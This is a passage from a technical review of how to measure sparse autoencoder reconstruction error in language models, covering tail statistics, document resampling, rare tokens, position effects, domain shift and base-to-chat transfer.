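Suppose for the moment that tokens are independent. Of 100,000 tokens, about 100 will lie above the true 99.9% quantile, give or take 10, since the standard deviation of such a count is roughly the square root of the count. The size of the tail is therefore uncertain by about 10%, but the quantile itself is uncertain by only about 3% if $\alpha$ is 3.5. At the 99.99% level, the same sample has only about ten tokens in the tail, give or take three, so a comparably precise estimate would need a million tokens.

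A large sample can still miss a rare context entirely. If a context occurs independently once in ten million tokens, the chance that it appears at least once in a million-token evaluation is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

For a 95% chance of seeing a context that occurs once per 10 million tokens, a random sample needs about 30 million tokens. If the occurrences come in bunches of twenty per document, the chance of seeing one in a million tokens falls to about 0.5%. Quantiles from a random sample therefore can't be relied on to reflect the error in contexts this rare, and measuring it in a particular one requires deliberately collecting examples.

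Tokens from the same document are not independent in any case. One long table of figures, or one page in a language the dictionary handles badly, can put hundreds of tokens in the tail at once. Survey statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect,

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens per document and $\rho$ is the correlation between two tokens of the same document. Dividing the number of tokens by the design effect gives the number of independent tokens that would be equally informative.

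Engels and colleagues used a sample of 300 documents of 824 tokens for a different purpose. If we assume a correlation of $\rho = 0.05$ for a sample of that size, the design effect is $1 + 823 \times 0.05 = 42.15$, so the 247,200 tokens are equivalent to about 5,900 independent ones. About 247 tokens lie above the 99.9% quantile, but they provide only about as much information as six independent tokens would. Longer documents would hardly help, because $n$ documents are never equivalent to more than $n/\rho$ independent tokens, which here is 6,000, however large $m$ becomes.

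The next table applies the same arithmetic to the two samples SAEBench uses, one for loss recovered and one for sparsity, assuming each sequence comes from a different document. The correlation is 0.05 throughout.

| Sample | Tokens | Design effect | Equivalent independent tokens | Equivalent tokens above the 99.9% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 documents × 824 | 247,200 | 42.15 | 5,900 | 6 |
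| 5,000 × 200 (the invented results table) | 1,000,000 | 10.95 | 91,000 | 91 |
| 3,200 × 128 (SAEBench, loss recovered) | 409,600 | 7.35 | 56,000 | 56 |
| 32,000 × 128 (SAEBench, sparsity) | 4,096,000 | 7.35 | 557,000 | 557 |

The benchmark's larger sample would support a decent estimate of the 99.9% quantile and a rough one of the 99.99% quantile. But short sequences leave out later positions, where Gao and colleagues find that tokens are harder to reconstruct. Using many documents of a few hundred tokens each, and reporting a smaller set of long documents separately, seems a reasonable compromise.

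The correlation of 0.05 is only an assumption, and the true value might differ between rows of a results table. For each quantile, the relevant correlation depends on whether two tokens from the same document tend to exceed that quantile together. If a few unusual documents supply most of the tail, the correlation could be much higher there than around the median.

### Resampling whole documents

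Resampling documents, a form of the bootstrap, gives confidence intervals without requiring a value for $\rho$. For a sample of 300 documents, each repetition draws 300 with replacement, keeps every token of each document drawn, and recomputes the results table. The interval for each number in the table is the middle 95% of its values over a thousand repetitions.

An evaluator can compare two dictionaries by computing both tables on the same resampled documents and recording the difference each time. Much of the variation between documents should then cancel, since SAEs of different sizes tend to have high error in the same contexts. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses 10,000 paired resamples for most of its intervals. The number of resamples matters much less than whether the evaluator resamples documents or individual tokens. In the 300-document example, resampling individual tokens would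 make the intervals too narrow by a factor of about 6.5, the square root of the design effect, regardless of the number of resamples.

The bootstrap is unreliable at the extreme end. It can't produce an error larger than the largest in the sample. If one document supplies most of a tail, about 37% of the resamples will omit it, so the tail mean will vary widely between resamples. An evaluator should therefore state how many documents contribute to each tail. A sensible rule of thumb is to leave a row blank when fewer than about thirty documents contribute.

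Tail statistics can vary by chance across training runs as well as documents, so comparing two SAE designs using one run of each may mislead about which has the thinner tail. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random seeds each, and on several benchmark metrics a different variant scored best with each seed. Reconstruction error averaged over all tokens was steadier across seeds, but a tail mean averages far fewer tokens and is probably noisier. In a study of whether important latents recur across training runs, Delisle and Tan resampled seeds and evaluation articles together, an approach that would also suit tail statistics.

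### Reporting by group without chasing noise

Evaluators should also break the results down by groupings such as domain, token frequency and position, because a tail that is unremarkable overall can hide very large errors on one kind of text. *Tokenized SAEs* shows, in three layers of one model, that squared error on single tokens falls as the token becomes more common in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Later tokens are also harder to reconstruct, which Gao and colleagues tentatively attribute to activations there containing more features.

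For each group, a report should describe the distribution of error within the group and the group's share of the overall tail. The distribution calls for a separate median, 90% quantile and 99% quantile, all measured from the same overall mean activation. Higher quantiles can't usually be estimated well, because a group with 1% of a million tokens has only ten above its own 99.9% quantile, and effectively fewer if those tokens are clustered. The group's share of the tail has to appear alongside its share of all tokens, since a group can supply much of the tail merely by being large. If source code makes up 5% of all tokens and 40% of the worst thousandth, it is eight times as common there as in the sample.

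Reporting the worst of many groups can mislead. Twenty domains, five frequency bands and two position bands make 200 groups. If the dictionary reconstructed all of them equally well, a test at the 5% level would still flag about ten. The highest of 200 independent estimates with the same true value typically lies about 2.75 standard errors above it, so the worst group's error would also be exaggerated. If each standard error is 10% of the estimate, that group will look about 27% worse than it is. Small groups have the noisiest estimates, so they tend to fill both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

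It helps to choose the groups before looking at the errors and to state how many there were. An evaluator can also require stronger evidence for each group. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of groups, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags.

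Splitting the documents is simpler and also avoids the exaggeration. A researcher can use half of them to find the groups that look worst and the other half to measure those groups again. This also works for patterns noticed while reading the printed tokens. If the fifty worst tokens seem to include many chemical formulas, the researcher can check by writing down a definition of "chemical formula" and then counting them in documents that nobody has read yet.

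## Which tokens and contexts are reconstructed worst

The worst-reconstructed tokens usually have several possible explanations at once. They may be rare, sit far into a long document, or have activations with unusually large norms. Published evidence on each explanation mostly covers average error, not the tail, and none of the three seems sufficient to pick out the tokens that a dictionary reconstructs badly.

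### Rare tokens

*Tokenized SAEs* provides the most direct evidence on how reconstruction error varies with token frequency. Thomas Dooms and Daniel Wilhelm gave GPT-2 small one token at a time, preceded only by the beginning-of-sequence token, and measured how well a public set of SAEs reconstructed the activations. At layers 5, 8 and 11, squared error was lower for tokens that were more frequent in OpenWebText. The 92,000 most common pairs of tokens showed the same trend, but weaker, with low error on pairs such as "of the" and "in the". Dooms and Wilhelm suggest that the trend is weaker because few pairs are as frequent as the most common single tokens, and because common pairs consist of common tokens.

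They explain the trend as a case of imbalanced regression, in which a model fitted to uneven data does worst on the values it seldom meets. The argument has four steps:

1. In a model that reads left to right, an activation depends only on the current token and those before it. Near the start of a sequence, that leaves few possible activations.
2. Short runs of tokens recur constantly in the training text. Many of them are more than a million times as frequent in OpenWebText as an arbitrary run of the same length.
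3. Training minimises total squared error, so an activation influences the dictionary in proportion to how often it occurs.
4. The SAE therefore devotes latents to the commonest tokens, while less common tokens share latents with others of similar meaning and get a rougher approximation.

A small calculation shows how strong the third step can be. Suppose one reconstruction has to serve two activations, $a$ and $b$, and that $a$ makes up a share $p$ of their occurrences. The reconstruction with the lowest average squared error is $pa + (1-p)b$, which leaves errors of

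$$(1-p)^2\|a-b\|^2 \ \text{ at } a, \qquad p^2\|a-b\|^2 \ \text{ at } b.$$

If $a$ is 99 times as common as $b$, then $p$ is 0.99 and the error at $b$ is 9,801 times the error at $a$. A real SAE combines many latents and is far less constrained, but training still favours common activations in the same way.

Studies of the latents fit this account. *Tokenized SAEs* reports that common token sequences activate fewer latents than rare ones do, and that 76% of the latents at layer 8 activate on at least one token shown alone. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined latents in layer 0 of GPT-2 small that each encode a single token. Tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency account for 66.5% of these latents, the top thousand for 5.7%, and all rarer tokens for 27.8%. The paper calls the middle range a "Goldilocks zone", where tokens are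 common enough to have their own latent but not so common that their meaning depends mostly on context.

The three ranges differ greatly in size, however. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so if the ranking covers all of them, the top range has 5.7% of the latents per thousand tokens, the middle range about 7.4% and the bottom range about 0.7%. By this estimate, the most common tokens have nearly as many latents per token as those in the middle range, and rare tokens have far fewer. But several shared latents may still reconstruct a token well even if it has no latent of its own.

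Newer models also have many latents tied to a few tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested the latents that ranked highest in searches for reasoning features, in models including Gemma 3 4B and 12B. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of these latents got more than half of their total activation from just 30 tokens. These are selected latents, and the paper doesn't report how much they contribute to reconstruction error. No published test appears to repeat the frequency measurement on a current model.

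So the main result comes from one small model from 2019. It also uses squared error, so some of the trend could come from rare tokens having activations with larger norms. The bigger problem is that the tokens were tested without context, immediately after the beginning-of-sequence marker. The theory predicts that an SAE will memorise repeated examples like these, but almost all tokens in real text follow other text.

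Dooms and Wilhelm checked whether activations in ordinary prompts resemble those of the final token shown alone. More than 20% of the time, the prompt's activation was closer to that of its own final token, or a near-identical one, than to that of any other token in the vocabulary. This is far above chance, and it held even for the first-generation Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. But a different token was closer in many of the remaining cases, so a token's error when shown alone is at best a rough guide to its error in a sentence.

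### Rare next tokens and a different kind of compression

Frequency also matters for product quantization, a compression method unrelated to SAEs that cuts each vector into pieces and replaces every piece with the closest entry in a small table. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that uses this method to save space when storing the activations of GPT-2 XL over about 117 million tokens of text. Each stored activation is labelled with the token that came next. When the model reads new text, the system looks up similar activations and uses their labels to adjust the prediction.

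The activations stored for rare tokens had larger compression errors. Their distances from the centre of their group also varied more, relative to the average distance. For tokens that occurred fewer than ten times, the closest stored activation usually belonged to a different token.

Like an SAE, product quantization fits a limited set of vectors to data in which common cases dominate, so the result makes a frequency effect in SAEs more plausible. But "rare" here describes the next token, while *Tokenized SAEs* sorted by the token at which the activation arises. The frequencies of adjacent tokens are nearly unrelated (Nishida and colleagues found a correlation of −0.12), so the result can't confirm that SAEs do badly at rare tokens. It suggests that an evaluator should also group SAE errors by the frequency of the next token, because a model about to produce an unusual word may be in an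 unusual state even when the current word is "the".

### Late positions and long contexts

Gao and colleagues found that error rises with position, but their sequences were only 64 tokens long. *Gemma Scope* measured it across 1,024 tokens in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, and the pattern depended on which part of the model the SAE reconstructed. In the residual stream, error rose steeply over the first few tokens, then more and more slowly. For the outputs of attention layers, it was essentially flat after about 100 tokens. For the outputs of MLP layers, which process each position separately, it peaked around the tenth token and then declined slightly. *Gemma Scope* speculates that MLP layers mostly handle local patterns such as short phrases, which need little earlier text.

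About 90% of the tokens in a 1,024-token sequence come after the first 100, so position can explain little of the variation in error among most tokens, at least for the attention and MLP SAEs.

Gao and colleagues attribute the rise to later activations containing more features. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Priors in Time*. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations at each position, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary from one text to another. It increased steadily with position in both models they tested, but stayed almost constant in an artificial signal they built to have the same statistics at every position.

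Lubana and colleagues point out that SAE training applies the same sparsity rule at every position, which assumes that each position needs about the same number of latents. JumpReLU and BatchTopK let the number vary, but their training doesn't adjust for late tokens. Lubana and colleagues also find that up to 80% of the variance of an activation can be expressed using the activations of the preceding 500 tokens. An SAE can't use this overlap because it encodes each token separately. These findings could explain the position effect, although their link to the size of the error at late positions is an inference.

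The effect is far larger when the text is longer than the sequences used to train the SAE. In 2024, two researchers tested GPT-2 small SAEs on 1,024-token sequences from the same corpus as the SAEs' 128-token training sequences. Up to position 128, reconstruction error and the number of active latents looked normal. Beyond it, both rose sharply, and replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions worsened its predictions much more. The early layers were affected most, while some later layers stayed close to normal until about position 200.

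Activations at late positions were very slightly shorter than at early ones, so their length does not explain the higher error. A likelier cause at layer 0 is that GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position, and an SAE trained on 128-token contexts never receives the vectors for later positions. This explanation is less convincing at later layers, where activations are about ten times as large and the position vector is only a small part of them. However, these activations still contain information about position. Gao and colleagues found that the two most frequently active latents in their layer 8 SAEs respond to position, with one firing more as the text goes on and the other firing more near the beginning.

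In this experiment, 896 of the 1,024 positions (87.5%) lay beyond the training length, so the badly reconstructed tokens made up most of the sample rather than a tail, and even the median would have shown the problem. Anyone using an SAE on long documents or conversations should find out how long its training sequences were and report the error quantiles separately for positions within and beyond that length.

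### How well token identity predicts error

Engels and colleagues compared several predictors of error on the same tokens. They ran Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and dropped the first 200 positions of each because earlier tokens are easier to reconstruct. That left about 247,000 activations per model. They used 150,000 of these to fit a linear formula,

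$$\|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|_2^2 \approx a^{\mathsf T} x_t + b,$$

and tested it on the other 97,000. With about 50 active latents per token, the formula explained roughly 80% to 95% of the variation in squared error at most layers, though less in the first few and the last few.

Engels and colleagues use features missing from the dictionary to explain why a linear formula can predict a squared length. Suppose a missing feature $i$ has a direction $y_i$ of length one, at right angles to all other features, and always has strength $s_i$ when present. Each time it is present, it adds $s_i^2$ to the squared error. If $a$ is the sum of $s_i y_i over all missing features, $a^{\mathsf T}x_t$ also adds $s_i^2$ for each one present at the token, so the formula is exact. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the formula is only approximate for them.

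For Gemma 2 9B and SAEs with 131,000 latents, Engels and colleagues then tried four simpler predictors in place of the full activation: token identity, the number of active latents, the activation's norm and the model's loss. All four did significantly worse than the full activation, except in the first few layers, where token identity did better. This exception makes sense because early layers mostly process single tokens.

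The result limits how much token frequency can explain. Each token has a single frequency, so with enough data, frequency can't predict error better than token identity can. If token identity is a weak predictor, the same token must be reconstructed well in some contexts and badly in others, and a list of rare tokens will describe the high-error tail poorly.

Two features of the comparison weaken this conclusion. The full activation had a large advantage because it has thousands of entries and already contains much of the information in the simpler predictors, including its own length. Token identity was probably at a disadvantage because a regression has to estimate a separate value for each token in the vocabulary, and many rare tokens would appear once or not at all among 150,000 examples. The result may therefore understate the effect of identity for the rare tokens in question.

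None of this contradicts *Tokenized SAEs*, because a real difference in averages can explain very little of the variation between individual tokens. Take an invented dictionary in which rare tokens make up 4% of the text and have a mean relative error of 0.15, against 0.10 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.08 within each group. The variance between the two groups is

$$0.04 \times 0.96 \times (0.15 - 0.10)^2 \approx 0.0001,$$

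while the variance within them is $0.08^2 = 0.0064$. Rarity raises the average error by half, but it accounts for only about 1.5% of the variance. An evaluator can do the same calculation for token identity by comparing the variance between tokens with the variance among uses of the same token, restricted to tokens that occur often enough to give a reliable average.

### Why larger dictionaries have trouble with the same tokens

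The agreement between small and large SAEs is another sign that error depends on what the activation contains. Engels and colleagues tested it on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and their explanation divides the error into three parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \text{absent features} + \text{dense component} + \text{introduced error}.$$

Absent features are those with no latent in the dictionary. The dense component is anything in the activation that a few directions can't represent, such as noise. The introduced error comes from the SAE's imperfect estimates of the features it has learned. A larger dictionary reduces the error from absent features and, on this account, leaves the other two parts mostly unchanged. Even the smallest SAE in the comparison has about 16,000 latents, so much of its error at a token may already come from those two parts.

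These parts can't be measured directly. Engels and colleagues instead fit a linear map from the activation to the whole error vector, and separated the error that the map predicts from the remainder. Their tests on artificial data suggest that the predictable part consists mostly of absent features and the dense component, and the remainder mostly of introduced error. On a sample of 100 tokens from the Pile, the predictable part shrank as the dictionary grew, while the remainder stayed about the same size at each token. Including the size of the remainder slightly improved forecasts of a larger SAE's error, explaining at most 5% of the variance that was otherwise unexplained.

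If this pattern holds for the tail, a researcher could use a small SAE to find tokens that a much larger one will also reconstruct badly. However, the published test covers all tokens, and two SAEs could agree well overall while differing about which tokens belong to the worst thousandth. Counting the tokens that appear in both SAEs' worst thousandths would test this directly. In a sample of 247,200 tokens, the worst thousandth is about 247 tokens, and two unrelated lists of that length would share about 0.25 tokens on average. If the small and large SAEs shared 150, the small one would be a useful guide. An overlap of ten would show that some of the worst errors persist across SAE sizes, but the small SAE would miss most of the larger one's tail.

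### Separating causes that occur together

Rare tokens, large-norm activations and late positions tend to occur in particular kinds of text, so grouping the high-error tokens by only one of these properties can mislead. The table below describes an invented sample of a million tokens in which technical text is hard to reconstruct and token rarity has no effect on the error.

| Text | Tokens | Number | In the worst thousandth | Rate |
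|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | Rare | 18,000 | 9 | 0.05% |
| Ordinary prose | Common | 882,000 | 441 | 0.05% |
| Technical | Rare | 20,000 | 110 | 0.55% |
| Technical | Common | 80,000 | 440 | 0.55% |

When the two kinds of text are combined, 0.31% of rare tokens and 0.09% of common ones are in the tail. This more than threefold difference arises only because rare tokens are concentrated in technical text. Rarity would also be a poor way to flag tail tokens, since rare tokens make up only 119 of the 1,000 tail tokens and 99.7% of rare tokens are not in the tail.

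A real evaluation should therefore start by comparing rare and common tokens within the same kind of text, the same range of positions and a similar range of activation lengths. Frequencies should come from the SAE's training corpus or a similar one, since a token that is rare on the web may be common in source code. In models where one direction dominates the variance, an activation's length mostly reflects that direction, so the evaluator should measure length and error without it, as Delisle and Tan do when they score the other directions separately.

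With three or four groupings, many cells will contain too few tail tokens to compare, so regression is more practical. Ordinary regression estimates how each factor changes the average error, which may differ from its effect in the tail. Quantile regression can instead estimate how the 99% quantile changes with each of frequency, position and activation length while holding the other two fixed. The number of active latents should be left out of this regression. If late tokens contain more features, they may both activate more latents and have larger errors, so holding the number of latents fixed would hide part of the position effect.

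Evaluators can also change the text and run the model again, which is stronger evidence than any regression:

- **Position.** Put unrelated text in front of a passage. If the error at a token rises, its position or the extra text matters. Deleting the opening of a document is a less clear test, because it moves the token forward and also removes relevant context.
- **Context.** Keep the position fixed and replace everything before the last sentence with text of the same length from another document. A token that still has a large error probably owes it to the nearby words.
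- **Token.** Replace a rare word with a common synonym of the same number of tokens. A large fall in error would point to the word itself.

These edits need a control group. Tokens chosen for their extreme error will tend to have lower error after almost any change, just as students with the worst marks in one exam tend to do a little better in the next. An evaluator should therefore make a comparable but irrelevant edit to the contexts of other tokens from the same tail, such as swapping a common word earlier in the passage for another, and count only the difference between the two changes in error.

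## How error changes on unusual domains

A domain is a kind of text, such as source code, company filings or parliamentary debates in Finnish. Most published scores average over a mixture of domains, so a dictionary can do badly on a small one without any visible effect on the score. Suppose the relative error is 0.15 on ordinary text and 0.40 on a domain that makes up 0.5% of tokens. The average over the whole corpus is

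$$0.995 \times 0.15 + 0.005 \times 0.40 = 0.15125,$$

which is only 0.00125 higher than on ordinary text alone. Someone who uses the SAE on nothing but that domain gets an average error of 0.40.

The 99% quantile isn't much more sensitive. However large the domain's errors are, they can raise the overall 99% quantile only to about the 99.5% quantile of ordinary text. The 99.9% quantile could reveal the problem, since the domain has enough tokens to fill the whole worst thousandth, but only if its errors are larger than the worst errors on ordinary text. Measuring error on the domain separately is the reliable approach.

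### Missing features and encoder mistakes

Error can rise on an unusual domain because the dictionary lacks some of the domain's features. For example, an SAE trained mostly on English may have no latent for a grammatical case that English doesn't have. Error can also rise when the dictionary has all the right directions. If the domain contains familiar features in combinations or at strengths that were rare in training, the encoder may activate the wrong latents or give them the wrong values.

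A made-up dictionary with two latents shows the difference. Its decoder directions have length one and a dot product of 0.6, and the mean activation is zero. The encoder scores each latent by the dot product of its direction with the activation, then sets any score below 0.7 to zero.

| Activation | Encoder's code | Relative error | Best code | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature alone, strength 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
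| First feature alone, strength 0.5 | (0, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0 |
| Both features, strength 1 | (1.6, 1.6) | 0.36 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| First feature plus an equally strong missing one at right angles to both directions | (1, 0) | 0.50 | (1, 0) | 0.50 |

If training text contained these features only one at a time and at full strength, this encoder would look perfect. At half strength, the first feature falls below the threshold and disappears. When both features are present, each adds 0.6 to the other's score, so the reconstruction is 1.6 times as long as it should be. A better encoder would fix both cases without changing the dictionary. No encoder could do better in the last row, because the dictionary has no direction for the missing feature.

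### Re-encoding with the decoder frozen

The same comparison works on a real SAE. An evaluator keeps the decoder as it is, ignores the encoder, and searches for the code that reconstructs each activation best:

$$\min_{z}\ \|x_t - b_{\text{dec}} - W_{\text{dec}}\,z\|_2^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ nonzero entries, none negative.}$$

Researchers call this inference-time optimisation. Finding the exact minimum is impractical with thousands of latents, but a greedy search gives a good approximation. It adds the latent whose direction best matches the remaining error, refits the values of all the latents chosen so far, and repeats until it has $k$ of them. Adding an intermediate step makes the test more informative:

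1. Record the error with the encoder's own code.
2. Keep the latents that the encoder chose, but refit their values by least squares. Any fall in error comes from values that were wrong.
3. Let the search choose the latents too. Any further fall comes from latents that the encoder should have chosen and didn't.
4. Repeat all three steps on ordinary text.

The last step matters because some error will remain on any text, including the dense component that Engels and colleagues describe. The useful quantity is the increase from ordinary text to the domain, as in these invented results:

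| Text | Encoder's code | Refitted values | Free search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Domain A | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Domain B | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

Error is 0.25 higher in both domains than on ordinary text. In domain A, 0.24 of the increase remains after the search, which points to missing features. In domain B, only 0.05 remains, so most of the increase comes from the encoder.

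If the limit $k$ let the search use thousands of latents, a dictionary with many more latents than the activation has entries could reproduce almost any activation, and every feature would seem to be present. Setting $k$ to the number of latents that the encoder used at that token makes the comparison fair, but designs such as JumpReLU may activate too few latents on unfamiliar text. The search would then have too few as well, and some of the encoder's failure would look like missing features. An evaluator should therefore also run the search with $k$ set to the average number of latents the encoder uses on ordinary text.

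Even with a small $k$, the search can reproduce part of a missing feature by combining unrelated latents. Among 16,384 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of an activation in Gemma 2 2B, the best single match captures about 0.7% of the squared length of a new random direction, but fifty chosen greedily capture roughly a fifth. The effect should be smaller in a real code, where most of the latents are needed to represent other features. The evaluator can measure it by adding a known random direction to ordinary activations and checking how much of that direction the search reproduces. The greedy search may also miss the best code, which would make the missing features seem more important than they are.

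### Measured differences between domains

*Gemma Scope* compares its SAEs across subsets of the Pile by the loss added after splicing, which it plots without listing the values. These SAEs have about 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B and 131,000 for Gemma 2 9B. Google DeepMind trained each on 8 billion tokens with the same distribution as the pretraining text of Gemma 1, the previous generation. The added loss is lowest on DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of generated exercises, and highest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings.

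The paper's conjecture is that Europarl is reconstructed poorly because the training text was mostly English. This is plausible, but Europarl also differs from ordinary web text in subject and style. Scoring its English part separately would help distinguish these explanations. If English debates were reconstructed as well as other English text and Finnish debates were reconstructed poorly, language would be the likelier cause. Re-encoding the Finnish activations would then show whether the dictionary lacks the features or the encoder misses them.

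The mathematics result shows that an unusual domain isn't necessarily difficult. *Gemma Scope* suggests that the exercises do well because they are so formulaic. But when text is so formulaic that the next token is almost certain, the model may predict it correctly even from a poor reconstruction, so a low added loss doesn't establish that the relative error is also low.

Comparing domains by FVU avoids that problem but can be misleading in models where a single direction dominates the variance. Delisle and Tan find that error along this direction is less than 0.3% of total error, so FVU is roughly the fraction of variance left unexplained in the other directions, multiplied by those directions' share of the total variance. Suppose an SAE leaves 20% of the variance in the other directions unexplained in two domains. If the dominant direction holds 97% of the variance in one domain and 94%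 in the other, the FVUs are 0.006 and 0.012. The second domain's FVU is twice as high, even though the SAE reconstructs the other directions equally well in both.

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested TopK SAEs on three kinds of unfamiliar text: web pages from after the model's training cutoff, company filings from the Edgar database, and HaluEval, a set of prompts designed to induce hallucinations. The table gives the size of the change in loss after splicing. For the rows marked "refitted", they adjusted the decoder to the new text and left the encoder unchanged.

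| SAE | Newer web text | Financial filings | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, original | 0.0185 | 0.0089 | 0.0406 |
| GPT-2 small, refitted | 0.0011 | 0.0037 | 0.0017 |
| Pythia-1.4B, original | 0.0216 | 0.0170 | 0.0252 |
| Pythia-1.4B, refitted | 0.0207 | 0.0098 | 0.0163 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | | | 0.0652 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refitted | | | 0.0602 |

For both of the smaller models, error is lowest on the financial filings, despite their specialised vocabulary, and highest on HaluEval. These rows cover only unfamiliar texts, so they don't show how much of each error would also occur on familiar text. The Llama SAE is a separate public release with 128,000 latents, so its higher error doesn't show that error increases with model size.

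Lim and colleagues explain the damage geometrically. They take the $r$ directions that hold most of the activations' squared length in the new domain and compare them with the $r$ main directions of the decoder. Let $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ be the projections onto these two sets of directions, and $\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}}\|_F$ the distance between them. They prove that projecting onto the decoder's directions loses more than projecting onto the best $r$ directions, by an amount between

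$$\frac{\lambda_r - \lambda_{r+1}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2,$$

where $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ are the average squared lengths of the new activations along their main directions. In a small artificial network, both $\Delta$ and the SAE's reconstruction error rose steadily as they made the input less like the training data.

This theory doesn't distinguish missing features from encoder mistakes. The SAEs for GPT-2 small and Pythia have 32 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, so their decoders can probably reach every direction with enough latents. Projecting onto $r$ main directions leaves out both this and the sparsity that makes some activations hard to represent.

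The refitted rows are more informative because refitting keeps the codes and changes the directions, the reverse of the re-encoding test. On HaluEval, refitting removes about 96% of the change in loss for GPT-2 small, 35% for Pythia and 8% for Llama. For GPT-2 small, the original codes evidently contain enough information to preserve the average loss once the decoder has suitable directions. That doesn't prove that the features were in the dictionary. If a missing feature always accompanies a known one, the refit can add the missing feature's direction to the known latent's. The refit also recalculates the decoder's offset, so it can account for anything present at every token in the domain, such as the text being in Finnish. Some of the improvement may also come from cancellation, since a splice can raise the loss at some tokens and lower it at others, leaving the average almost unchanged.

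Evaluators can measure how much of a domain's error comes from the offset without refitting anything. They average the error vectors over the domain and divide the squared length of this average by the mean squared error. If the result is 0.6, a constant shift accounts for 60% of the domain's squared error, and a better offset alone would remove that share.

### From base models to chat models

Chat models are made by training base models, which have only learned to predict text, to follow instructions and answer questions. Most public SAEs are trained on base models, so researchers often apply them to chat models. In 2024, researchers spliced SAEs from the middle layers of the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B into the corresponding chat models. The loss was similar to that with SAEs trained on the chat models. The same method failed for the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights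 had changed an unusual amount during chat training. Another evaluation found large degradation for Gemma 2B but not for Mistral-7B.

Even where the SAEs transferred well, they failed on activations with extreme norms, such as those at the beginning-of-sequence token. These were less than 1% of activations, but their errors spread through the rest of the sequence, so the researchers excluded them from much of the analysis. The transfer result therefore applies to the other 99%, and studying the tail of the error distribution would require including the excluded activations.

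*Gemma Scope* repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 9B. The chat model wrote 1,024 responses to prompts from the data used to fine-tune an early Gemini model, and SAEs trained on the base and chat models each reconstructed its activations. The base SAEs increased the loss only slightly more than the chat SAEs did, but the gap in FVU was larger. The paper suggests that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds a few new ones that barely affect the next token. Missing those new features would raise the FVU but leave the loss almost unchanged. A difference in activation norm doesn't seem to explain the gap, since rescaling the chat activations to the base model's average norm made the trade-off between sparsity and error very slightly worse.

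The chat SAEs are a weaker baseline than their name suggests. *Gemma Scope* trained them on the chat model's activations, but used the same pretraining documents as for the base SAEs instead of real conversations, with user-message markers at the start and model-response markers at the end. An SAE trained on real conversations might have much lower error than both the chat and base SAEs, which would make the base SAEs look worse.

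The added loss is particularly unreliable on text written by users. When the researchers spliced base SAEs into the chat model on user prompts, the loss sometimes went down. They explain that chat training rewards good responses but does not train the model to predict what users write. A reconstruction that removes some effects of chat training could therefore improve the prediction of user text while losing what distinguishes the chat model from the base model. This change would count as damage under KL divergence.

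Conversations also contain formatting tokens that ordinary web text lacks. *Gemma Scope* left the user prefix out of SAE training because its activations have much larger norms and it is the same in every document. Such markers recur throughout multi-turn conversations and transcripts of agents that call tools. Evaluations should report errors separately for these markers, user text, model text and tool output. They should also check whether long transcripts exceed the sequence length used to train the SAE. *Gemma Scope* left evaluation on multi-turn conversations to future work.

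*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues) also argues that the base model's features remain relevant after fine-tuning while their distribution changes. If so, most of the extra error on chat text should come from the encoder, and re-encoding should remove it. Earlier studies offer some evidence for new features too. They used crosscoders, which learn one shared dictionary for both models, and found concepts with no direction in the base model. But *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) addresses artefacts in this method, so an apparently new concept needs checking before it counts as missing from the base model.

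### Features that carry over to new domains

A dictionary doesn't always need a dedicated latent for a domain. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on image embeddings from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes, and left out every picture of a tench, a freshwater fish. They then tried to recognise each class from combinations of active latents. Leaving out the tench changed the error rate for each of the other nine classes by at most about 0.01.

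Detection of the tench itself did get worse, as measured by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pictures that are correct) and recall (the share of tench pictures found). A TopK SAE trained on all ten classes had a single latent that scored 0.98. Without tench pictures in training, the best combination of latents scored 0.80. For ReLU SAEs, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74. Without tench pictures, their precision was 0.94 and their recall 0.61, so latents learned from other classes were usually right when they flagged a tench but missed 39% of the tench pictures.

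This is good evidence that a new concept can be partly visible through familiar features. However, the tench is the easiest of the ten classes to separate in the original embeddings, so results might be worse for a less distinctive class. Zhang and colleagues also chose the combination of latents using labelled tench pictures, which someone looking for an unknown concept wouldn't have. F1 is also a poor measure of reconstruction, because a few latents can be enough to recognise a fish even if much of the embedding is lost.

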